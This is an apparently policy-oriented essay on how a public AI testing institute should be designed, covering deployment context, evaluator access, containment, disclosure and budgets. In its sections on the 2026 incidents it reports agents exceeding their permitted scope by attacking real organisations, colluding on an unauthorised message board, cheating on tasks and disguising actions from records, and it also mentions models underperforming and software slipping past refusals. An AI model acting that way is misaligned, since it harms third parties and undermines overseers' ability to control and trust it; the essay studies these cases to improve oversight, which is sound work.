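Developers can make a model more capable without changing the model. Researchers at Princeton University measured this in 2024 with SWE-agent, software that lets a model search, edit and run the files of a programming project. Of 2,294 real programming problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3% when it received some relevant files and had to write a fix in a single response. With SWE-agent, the same model solved 12.5%.

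*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes the same effect in biology. Software that lets a model plan, use other programs and act on their results can make it more capable than it is alone. The software can also lead the model to give help it would have refused if asked directly. One plausible reason is that the software divides a task into small steps, none of which looks suspicious.

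Companies regularly give their models new tools. If an institute tests a model in March and the developer adds a web browser and long-term memory in June, the March score may understate what the model can now do, even though the test was done correctly and the model itself hasn't changed. Customers also build tools for models, and the institute may never have seen them.

### ARIA, a test in three settings

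NIST has tried to measure how much results differ between the laboratory and ordinary use. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST tested the applications with a fixed list of prompts, with a red team that tried to make them break their rules, and with ordinary people who used them for a normal purpose.

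The tasks were deliberately harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. For example, a television guide that must not reveal the ending of a series stood in for a system that must protect secret information. The other tasks were planning meals around somebody's diet and planning a trip. Assessors annotated 508 conversations, and the human testers answered questionnaires about how reliable the application seemed. NIST (2025) combined the annotations and answers into risk scores from 0 to 10 (higher is riskier) and published three examples.

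| Application | Fixed prompts | Red team | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B: television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C: meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

(The scores are comparable along each row but not between applications, because the tasks differ.)

Application A looked almost faultless on the fixed prompts, but its score in ordinary use was more than three times as high (higher is worse). Application B did worse with ordinary users than with people trying to make it fail. Application C did worse on the fixed prompts than in ordinary use, perhaps because the eight prompts for meal planning included some awkward ones, such as a request for hamburgers that were "the more raw, the better". An institute with only the fixed-prompt results would have underestimated the problems with A and overestimated those with C.

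This is a small pilot, and its scores measure reliability in everyday tasks, so they cannot show that a biological or cyber test would be wrong by a similar amount. They do show that the testing method can change the result considerably, and that real use is not always worse. In each of the three examples, NIST's overall score equals the highest of the three results, which is a sensible rule for an official who would rather be too cautious.

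ARIA is a research programme and does not certify AI systems. Later versions will let agencies and industries set scores to match the risks they are willing to accept, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break several AI systems at an ARIA event in October 2024, but NIST never published the results, reportedly for political reasons. Hospitals and banks that buy these systems can use evidence from real use only if someone publishes it.

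### Why institutes should still test the model

A sceptic can reply that nobody can list the uses of a general-purpose model in advance, so officials who waited to know the context would never test anything. The Ada Lovelace Institute itself explains that developers find it hard to predict where such a model will be used and whom it will affect. A capability test is at least possible before release, and it shows which uses are worth worrying about. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly asked testers for early warning of what attackers would soon be able to do. One of their examples was a model that could carry out every stage of a hacking attack, and AISI now uses simulated networks to test for something close to that.

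Some abilities also matter in almost any setting. If a thief copies the model's weights, the safeguards of a filtered public service no longer protect anyone. In the table above, the theft would raise the expected harm from 0.1 to 10. A very capable model can also cause harm while its developer is using it internally, before any customer or sector regulator is involved. For these abilities, officials should assume that the worst plausible context will arise and test the model with its safeguards removed.

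Developers can also use the argument from context as an excuse, since they can always say that the danger lies in somebody else's product. If the law made every business that buys a model responsible for everything that happens where it uses the model, hundreds of businesses might repeat the same test badly or skip it.

A central institute also cannot know every sector. Its staff may be excellent at finding software flaws but have no idea how a nurse on a night shift reads a warning on a screen, which is a reason to share the work with people who do. Together, these objections support testing the model first for dangers that would be present wherever it is used, and then attaching conditions and further tests to particular uses.

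### Turning context into procedure

At least one developer supports the idea. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require companies to assess and reduce severe risks in ways "tailored to the model's deployment context". Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the proposal depends on evaluation methods that do not exist yet, so a legislature that copied the phrase would still have to decide what companies must do.

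The institute could start by requiring developers to declare the range of uses for each model they submit, including who may use it, through which products, with what tools, and under what safeguards and monitoring. Medicines regulators similarly license a drug for particular conditions and patients. The institute would test the model within the declared range and against the misuse it could foresee there. If a developer declared only "general use", the institute should test the model with the most powerful tools it can find and assume that some members of the public are determined attackers. This would give developers a reason to be more specific.

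The test results would determine the conditions on access. In the formula, checking users' identities reduces the number of attempts, and better filters reduce the chance that the safeguards fail. If a model can write working exploits, its developer could offer that ability only to verified security teams and give everyone else a version that refuses. The institute would have to test both versions and how easily someone could get a verified account under a false name.

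Staged release lets a developer widen access in steps. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing a small version in February and the largest in November, and looking for signs of misuse in between. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 also gave a limited group access first. The first stage gives the developer far more experience with the model than laboratory testing can. If 100,000 real requests pass without a failure, and the company would have noticed any failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.003%. With 1,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.3%. If the company notices only one failure in ten, the bound from real requests is about ten times higher.

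Early users are probably better behaved than later ones, so little misuse in the first stage of a release is weak evidence about what attackers will do later. The law would therefore need to set in advance what the developer must show before each expansion, such as the results of a new attempt by the institute to break the safeguards. Otherwise, staging only delays wider release. Staged release also works only while the developer can still withdraw access, so any publication of the weights has to come last.

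Monitoring continues after the final stage. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that detecting misuse afterwards is much easier than preventing it inside the model, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account and may also know about the crime. In 2024 they found little reliable evidence of how well companies did this, because the companies published so little. A law could require companies to report regularly on what their monitors found, how many accounts they closed and how they learned of cases the monitors had missed. It could also require reports of near misses, where luck prevented the harm, as British ministers are considering for essential services. Monitoring is also the only way to find effects that appear at scale. Weidinger and colleagues explain that an effect on each user may be too slight to detect in an experiment and still matter across a whole society.

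Retesting keeps the original result from going out of date. The law could require developers to notify the institute when they train a model further, give it important new tools, let it work for much longer without supervision, or open it to a new group of users. The institute would repeat only the tests whose results the change might affect. If a developer added a browser tool, for example, the institute would run more hijacking tests but probably wouldn't need to ask another set of biology questions. Under a similar rule in the EU's code of practice, companies that sign the code agree to update their report on a model when its abilities, tools or uses change enough to undermine their earlier case that the risk was acceptable.

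The triggers must not be too sensitive, because developers update their products constantly. If every update required official approval, companies would delay security fixes along with other changes. They should be able to fix a flaw immediately and tell the institute afterwards.

Sector regulators would assess the risks that the institute lacks the knowledge to judge. A financial regulator can judge whether a bank's staff would notice an AI agent's mistake before the money left the account, and a health regulator can arrange a trial in a clinic. The institute could share its testing tools and its results on the model, and lend staff, so that each regulator did not have to start from nothing. Many would need this help. According to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute found in a May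 2026 report that measuring harm after deployment was still difficult in the British public sector and that oversight often relied on self-assessment. The report called on regulators to build their own ability to evaluate AI.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would divide AI regulation between the federal government and the states. According to King, a supporter of the bill at the Foundation for American Innovation, federal rules would cover catastrophic risks from the largest developers, while states would generally remain free to regulate how people deploy and use AI. King also accepts that the model may one day be the wrong thing to regulate, because controls on it would miss later customisation. Under this division, state and federal regulators need a way to share what they find. If a state regulator finds a dangerous failure in one hospital's product and the model caused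 it, the other 49 states need to know.

### How the EU divides models from systems

The EU's AI Act already separates the supervision of AI models from the supervision of AI systems. The AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models, while other rules apply to AI systems according to their use. These rules are strictest for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or emergency care. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems.

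When a firm builds a tool for screening job applications on top of another company's model, the model's developer must give the firm enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do. The firm must then manage the tool's risks, test it for its intended purpose and monitor it in use. If the firm later modifies the tool substantially, it must assess the tool again, so the law already includes the principle of retesting for these systems. A national authority that suspects a problem in the underlying model can ask the AI Office for help.

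Separating the rules for models from the rules for systems works less well for a general chatbot. A chatbot is a system, but in ordinary use it is usually not a high-risk one, so most of the protection against its misuse has to come from the rules for models. The boundary is also artificial when one company makes both the model and the product, so the original Act allowed the AI Office to supervise a system whose provider had also developed the general-purpose model inside it.

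The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, affects both parts of this arrangement. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 was to make the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose developer also built the underlying model, while leaving AI in products such as medical devices and machinery to the existing product authorities. This allows one body to examine the model, its filters and its tools together, as a tester would want to, but it also makes the AI Office responsible for uses in sectors it may know little about.

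The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay does not affect the Commission's power to evaluate the models. So for at least 16 months, the EU can examine a model for large-scale dangers while a firm that uses it to screen job applicants has no duty under the Act to test the screening tool.

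## What access must the law secure, and how can tests be run safely?

The EU's AI Act lets officials demand a model's source code as well as access to the model through a programming interface. A tester learns very different things from the two. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that people who can only send a model questions cannot audit it properly. They wanted auditors to examine the network's internal workings and read the company's documents on how it trained and deployed the model.

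| Access | What a tester can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | What a customer could get the model to do | Whether a refusal conceals an ability |
| A version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past them | Why the model acts as it does |
| Written reasoning | Whether the model writes that it recognises a test or intends to break a rule | Reasoning it does not write down |
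| Further training | Whether a little training brings out an ability or removes refusals | How the company's own training shaped the model |
| Activations (the numbers inside the network as it works) and weights | Whether the network's internal state fits what the model writes | Whatever researchers cannot yet interpret |
| Training and test records | When a bad habit began, and what the company's own tests found | Anything the company did not record |
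| Interviews with staff | What worries the engineers, and which records to ask for | Anything they do not know or are afraid to mention |

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows why testers may need several kinds of access at once. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked the real company. OpenAI then let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. It concluded that the agents knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway, mainly to learn how the scoring worked, a motive that a list of their commands would hardly have revealed.

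They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. One said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why the agents took on tasks from one another. Investigating this explanation was outside the agreed scope and would probably have required training records. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause.

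Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that nobody could have caught the Hugging Face incident by testing a finished model, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some developers already share earlier versions. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model, including the British and American institutes, had received early checkpoints (copies saved during training) as well as the release candidates.

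A right to train the model further would help the institute test a model that performs below its ability, because training that rewards success at a task may bring out an ability the model had not shown. It would also let the institute test how outsiders could modify an open-weight model after release. AISI's researchers found in December that written reasoning was becoming a poorer guide to what a model is doing. If that continues, access to activations will matter more.

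A sensible statute would guarantee the first three kinds of access for every test. This would be a modest step, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The institute could demand the other kinds when it can state what question it would use them to answer. It would rarely need to copy the weights off the developer's computers, because it can train a model or study its activations there.

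### What Anthropic and OpenAI grant

Anthropic's terms for reviewers were restrictive until recently. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto their review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced much better terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff now have employee-like access, with company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. METR may disclose any such removal and whether its conclusions depended on the removed material.

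METR published the first results three weeks later in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

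METR still learned something from its access that the public could not have known. In August, Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

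Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". METR, a private nonprofit, had therefore seen evidence that a parliamentary committee was unable to see.

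OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. The terms that the company announced on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. They cover four organisations:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
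- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success.
- Transluce, a nonprofit, will spend six weeks on site reviewing the company's own alignment tests, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns.

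The assessors can get checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems when their task requires them. But in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

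Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can also request delays to publication. Apollo cannot publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

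Anthropic's terms look more generous on access. But under both sets of terms, the company has the most say over what counts as confidential and could decline to renew the arrangement.

### What a statute would add

A private evaluator has to stay on good terms with the companies it examines. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that, while drafting, they were aware they might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future. They said this affected some judgement calls, but they stood by their conclusions. An institute with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

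A statute should also let the institute set the scope of an investigation, as a regulator normally would after an accident. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the following week, when agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, although OpenAI had its own inquiry to run and gave the investigators more data when they asked.

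Employees need a right to speak to the institute in private, without the company's approval and without losing their jobs. Testers would then treat what an employee says as a lead and look for records to confirm it. This would protect the company from rumour better than a ban on unapproved conversations.

The company should have to preserve relevant records and confirm that it has handed over all of them. OpenAI told the investigators that it had not redacted the transcripts, and they noticed no sign that it had. But most of the transcripts appeared to be missing a little of the agents' activity, partly because of technical resets. Under a statute, the company would have to explain such gaps, and knowingly giving a false assurance could be a criminal offence.

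These powers would give officials access to valuable secrets, so the law should also restrict what officials can do. Staff should use what they learn only for safety and security, hold no shares in AI companies, and wait before taking a job with a rival of a company they have examined. Leaking a developer's secrets should be an offence. Foreign developers would reasonably fear that ministers might pass their secrets to a national champion, so the law should forbid that too.

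### The institute as a target

An institute would have access to models that nobody else can use, lists of unfixed weaknesses, and evidence of which models can help with weapons. Foreign intelligence services, criminals and rival companies would want all of this.

Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that somebody stole one of its access keys in March and used up a large amount of its credit on public models. In May, attackers systematically probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

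The precautions METR (2026) described in February give some idea of the minimum an institute needs. Only the researchers working on an unreleased model can use it or read its output, and even they refer to it by an animal codename. Staff log in with a phishing-resistant method, mostly from approved devices. METR tests and audits its security at least once a year and gets ongoing advice from outside experts. Each new employee also practises answering awkward questions, because information can leak in unexpected ways. For instance, a screen outside a meeting room may show the meeting's title, or an evaluator who denies having access to one model may reveal, by elimination, that METR has access to another.

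Model weights would be the most dangerous thing a state institute held, and every extra copy is another chance of theft, so the weights should normally stay with the developer. But if testers work on the developer's computers, the company can see the test questions and later train its model to do well on them.

Classified material makes this harder. Some of the most informative tests of weapons knowledge use facts that the government may not show to uncleared people, and the model's answers may be secret as well, so officials cannot run these tests on an ordinary company server. In 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration began testing an Anthropic model in a top-secret environment. It later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company's engineers were allowed to see, and they used the list to build a filter for nuclear conversations without seeing the secrets themselves.

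The best place for a test therefore depends on what it involves:

| Work | Best place | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Most tests of abilities and safeguards | The institute's offices, connected to a model on the developer's computers | The developer must not read or keep the test questions |
| Study of records, further training, activations, interviews | The developer's premises | Testers choose what to examine and can talk in private |
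| Tests with classified material | A government site approved for secrets, with a temporary copy of the model | Few cleared staff, no outside connection, and deletion of the copy afterwards |

Security clearance can take months, and governments often refuse it to foreigners and to people who have recently lived abroad. An institute that required the highest clearance for everyone would lose many good applicants. It could keep classified work in a small team and let other staff test safeguards, since most of that testing involves no state secrets. A few engineers at each developer would also need clearance so that the institute could explain classified findings to people able to fix the problems.

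### How tests reached real systems in 2026

The institute must also protect the outside world from its own tests. Three organisations failed to do this in 2026, each during cybersecurity tests of models that lacked some of their usual safeguards.

On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark, intending to isolate them from one another. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

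On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents after reviewing 141,006 runs in its own records. It had found six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The instructions had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the review had missed a batch of transcripts, and a wider search found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January. In September Anthropic reported that Claude had reviewed 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan, and that the company had found no other case as severe.

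AISI had given its agents internet access to measure the limits of what they could do. It ran one challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission, according to Cyber Daily. AISI noticed the unusual activity on 28 July, began to investigate within an hour and published an account a week later. Pinsent Masons reports that AISI ended the tests and quarantined the test environments. AISI acknowledged that it had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

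AISI and Anthropic differed most in how quickly they discovered the incidents. Anthropic disclosed the January break-in about eight months after it happened. A company or institute that reads only a sample of transcripts would probably miss such events. A random sample of 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six in which they occurred.

### What a test facility needs

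Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. A facility should therefore have several independent barriers, and its staff should assume one will fail.

The building and its network must isolate the models being tested, since Anthropic's case shows that telling a model it is offline does little. Before each series of tests, someone who did not build the environment should check that it has no outside connection. Testers must also isolate agents from each other, unless the test is about cooperation. They should remove impossible tasks where they can and write down plainly what the agents may not do, though neither step replaces a barrier.

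Some tests will lose realism if the model cannot reach the internet. The institute can copy the websites it needs onto its own network, which is less realistic than a live connection but much safer. If a test requires a live connection, a senior official should approve it in writing, limit which addresses the model can reach and have staff watch throughout.

The facility should monitor every run as it happens, and the people on watch must be able to stop the test without asking anyone. It must keep its records on separate machines that the agents cannot alter. This matters because, in small experiments, about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained actions that agents had successfully disguised.

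AI will have to do much of the transcript reading. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. The analysis contained errors that they did not notice for some time. Copies of the same model had also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it was misleading them. An institute should use AI monitors from a different developer than the one whose model it is testing, and check a good part of the monitors' work by hand.

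When a test escapes containment, the institute should immediately tell the victims, the national cyber agency and the model's developer. METR acknowledges that a full investigation can take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The law could require a short public notice within days and a full report later. Someone outside the institute should write the full report, so that the institute isn't investigating itself. Developers and their contractors should have the same duties, since they run far more of these tests than any government does.

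### What the public can see

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives the strongest reason for publishing evidence as well as verdicts. The study of how people might lose control of AI is too young to have settled methods for auditors to apply. If evaluators publish a judgement but keep their evidence private, other researchers cannot correct them or use the result to build a standard.

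Companies object that publication gives away trade secrets. Anthropic said its redactions removed information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate reason, because if METR had published a more efficient way to train models, it might have accelerated the thing it was warning about. But a company could give the same reason for hiding an embarrassing result. According to PulseAugur, METR also sees drawbacks in disclosure rules, which may leak competitive information and encourage developers not to look for risks. A legal duty to test would ease the second problem, since the institute would look for risks even if the developer didn't.

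Misuse is a separate worry, because a description of a successful attack on a safeguard also serves as instructions until the developer has repaired the safeguard. But the institute can report that the attack worked and how hard it was without giving the method, and most readers need no more than that. OpenAI and the Hugging Face investigators reached a similar compromise over trade secrets. The company allowed the investigators to quote thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, and they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases.

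A public summary could safely follow this division:

| Subject | In the public summary | In the confidential report only |
|---|---|---|
| Model and access | Version, test dates, and what access the institute received or was refused | Training methods and other trade secrets |
| Abilities | Risks tested, number of attempts, limits on computation, scores with their uncertainty | Private test questions, and transcripts that would help an attacker |
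| Safeguards | Whether testers got past them, and roughly how much work it took | The methods that worked |
| Weapons | Whether the model added materially to what public sources offer | What the help consisted of |
| Repairs | The type of problem and whether the developer has fixed it | Details of flaws that remain open |
| Test incidents | Who was affected, how long it lasted and how staff found it | The technical route |
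| Redactions | What kind of evidence is missing, and which conclusions depend on it | The evidence itself |

The institute should draft the summary, and the company should have a short, fixed period to object. If they cannot agree, a judge or an independent reviewer with the right clearance should decide. The full version should go to a few legislators who can read secret material, like the members of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the spy agencies. Parliament could then have examined the evidence that Anthropic withheld in December, and the company's rivals would not have seen it.

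Governments also suppress findings, as NIST reportedly did for political reasons with its results on 139 ways to break AI systems. The law should therefore require the institute's director to publish findings by a fixed date, allow ministers to remove passages only for national security reasons, and require the summary to note any removal.

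## How much staff, money and computing does an institute need?

CAISI has about $15 million a year. In May 2026 IFP estimated that CAISI needs $26 million to do a minimal version of its job and $84 million to do all of it. Both figures cover only the tasks CAISI already has under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, so compulsory testing would cost more.

### What $84 million would buy

The $15 million is a $10 million appropriation from Congress for the 2026 fiscal year plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. With $26 million, CAISI could write baseline standards and run its core tests on new American and foreign models, but would have little time for industry or foreign partners. With $84 million, it could run many more tests more often and help the intelligence agencies decide what information to collect on foreign AI projects.

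IFP divides the work into four streams, and most of the cost is staff. It estimates about $350,000 for each technical employee, based on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, multiplied by 1.8 to cover other employment costs. IFP then adds support staff and 10% for overhead. It adds a further 10% of that subtotal for contracts and grants and 8% for computing.

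| Item | Annual cost | People, at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Bring frontier AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor AI progress and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Leadership and support staff | about $12.7 million | 36 |
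| Other overhead | about $6.5 million | – |
| Contracts and grants | about $7.1 million | – |
| Computing | about $5.7 million | – |
| Total | $84 million | about 185 |

The last four costs follow from IFP's total and percentages, assuming the four workstreams contain only staff costs. IFP assumed one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, which would give only 15 to 25 support workers, so part of the $12.7 million may belong elsewhere. At the same rates, CAISI's current $15 million would pay for about 33 people.

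### Which assumptions are weak?

The cost per employee is a reasonable average, though IFP concedes that its flat rate is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. The multiplier of 1.8 comes from NIST's internal running costs, so the further 10% for overhead may count some costs twice, but removing that 10% would lower the total by less than $8 million.

IFP's assumption that evaluations, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates" is more doubtful. Models went from failing all of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges to passing most of them in about a year. If tests become outdated that quickly, the engineers will have to keep updating them instead of moving to other work, and the $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, the largest item in the table, will be a permanent cost.

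The computing share looks too small. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Suppose an institute gives each model 20 tasks of that length, makes ten attempts at each, and pays an average of $10 per million tokens (an invented figure, since real prices vary widely). Testing one model would cost $200,000, and testing 26 models a year would cost $5.2 million, nearly the whole computing budget, for one kind of risk. With a limit of a billion tokens per attempt, the annual cost would be $52 million.

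AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Analysing the results also takes computing. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of credit to analyse their transcripts, so this one inquiry used the equivalent of 7% of IFP's annual figure.

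A law could reduce the institute's costs by making developers supply the computing for tests of their own models. The institute would have to set the amount, because a developer could keep its model's score down by supplying too little. The requirement would not help with an open-weight model from a foreign developer that ignored the law. The institute would have to run that model on its own or rented machines, which it would also need for much of its research.

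The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, proposes an enlarged CAISI with its own high-security computing in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. FAS estimates that the centre would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. IFP's annual budget is within that range for running costs, but IFP has no equivalent of the set-up cost. A legislature that wanted classified tests on government machines should expect to pay for the building and hardware before the first test.

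### What would compulsory testing add?

An institute with a legal duty to test models can't decline one when its staff are busy, as a voluntary institute can. It has to have enough capacity to test whatever companies submit, or developers will wait in a queue, which the next section discusses.

Suppose that 26 models arrive each year and that each needs ten people for four weeks. On average, two models would be under test at a time, which would take 20 people. But companies often launch at about the same time, and testing five models at once would take 50 people. The 39 people in IFP's third workstream also have to follow AI progress abroad. If CAISI could spare 20 of them for testing, it would need about 30 more people to test five models at once.

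The institute would also need staff that a research body mostly doesn't. Companies will dispute whether the law covers a model, what counts as a trade secret and whether the institute followed its own procedures. Twenty lawyers and case officers seems a modest number to handle these disputes. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes five or six people, allowing for holidays and sickness, so two such posts, one for running tests and one for incident reports, need about 11.

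These additions come to 61 people. At IFP's rates, which include a share of overhead, contracts and computing, they would cost about $28 million. Quadrupling the original computing budget would add another $17 million, for a total of nearly $130 million a year. The staffing numbers are guesses, and a law that covered only five models a year would cost much less. But a government that takes on compulsory testing should expect to spend well above IFP's figure for an equipped centre.

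### Britain, the United States and the EU

AISI is the best equipped of the institutes compared here. AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a job advertisement from June 2026, puts its staff at about 200, of whom more than 100 are technical. The *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) of DSIT, the science and technology department that was then AISI's parent, gives the same figure for technical staff. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that AISI received £240 million of a £2 billion AI settlement in 2025. The settlement runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to Highways Magazine, so AISI's share averages £60 million a year, or $80 million at $1.33 to the pound. That is close to IFP's estimate for an equipped CAISI.

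| Body | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | About 200, more than 100 of them technical | £240 million over four years |
| CAISI | Enough money for about 33 at IFP's rates | About $15 million a year, including a loan |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and policy staff | Part of the European Commission's budget; about €9 million offered in 2025 for outside help with safety evaluations |

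The AI Office's total is not directly comparable with AISI's, because the Office also writes guidance, promotes AI in Europe and enforces the AI Act. Computing is even harder to compare. AISI's founders promised it priority access to Britain's public AI computers, but researchers throughout the country also use them. The government plans to expand the computers' capacity twentyfold.

If the United States spent the same share of its public spending on CAISI as Britain spends on AISI, it would spend about $470 million a year. AISI's £60 million is about 0.0043% of British public spending, which is roughly £1.4 trillion a year. That total includes local government, so a fairer comparison is with US federal, state and local spending combined, which is about $11 trillion. The same share of federal spending alone, about $7 trillion, would be $300 million. IFP claims the equivalent US budget would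 be $850 million, which looks far too high.

The $850 million figure would be right on federal spending alone only if AISI's budget were about £170 million a year. IFP may have divided AISI's budget by the day-to-day budgets of British departments, roughly £500 billion, which exclude most benefits and debt interest. Applying that share to the US total would give about $840 million, but the US total includes those costs. IFP's broader point still holds, since even $300 million is 20 times what CAISI has.

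### How Britain hired its testers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays less than the companies it examines, but much more than the civil service normally offers. Its *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for technical staff, puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000. The top level combines a base salary of £74,605 with a "technical allowance" of £70,395. The employer's pension contribution of almost 29% applies only to the base. The allowance lets AISI raise engineers' pay without promoting them to management, although a later government could probably cut an allowance more easily than a salary.

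Senior researchers cost more. In June 2026 the UK government advertised for two equal leaders of the AI Security Institute, a director and a chief research officer. It offered the director up to £162,500 and the chief research officer at least £230,000 (AI Security Institute, *Chief Research Officer*). CAISI faces the same problem, and IFP suggests using special federal pay authorities to pay its team leads more than the ordinary ceiling of $195,200.

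Hiring speed was another obstacle, because British law requires the civil service to recruit on merit through fair and open competition, which takes time. AI companies normally take about a week from a new employee's application to their first day, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission regulates civil service hiring and can allow exceptions. In 2024 AISI asked it for help, and they piloted "Class Approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people for specified types of role without an open competition. AISI still had to interview candidates several times, on technical skill and behaviour, and report on how it used the exceptions. The Commission then let AISI hire more people under the scheme, and has since offered it to other organisations.

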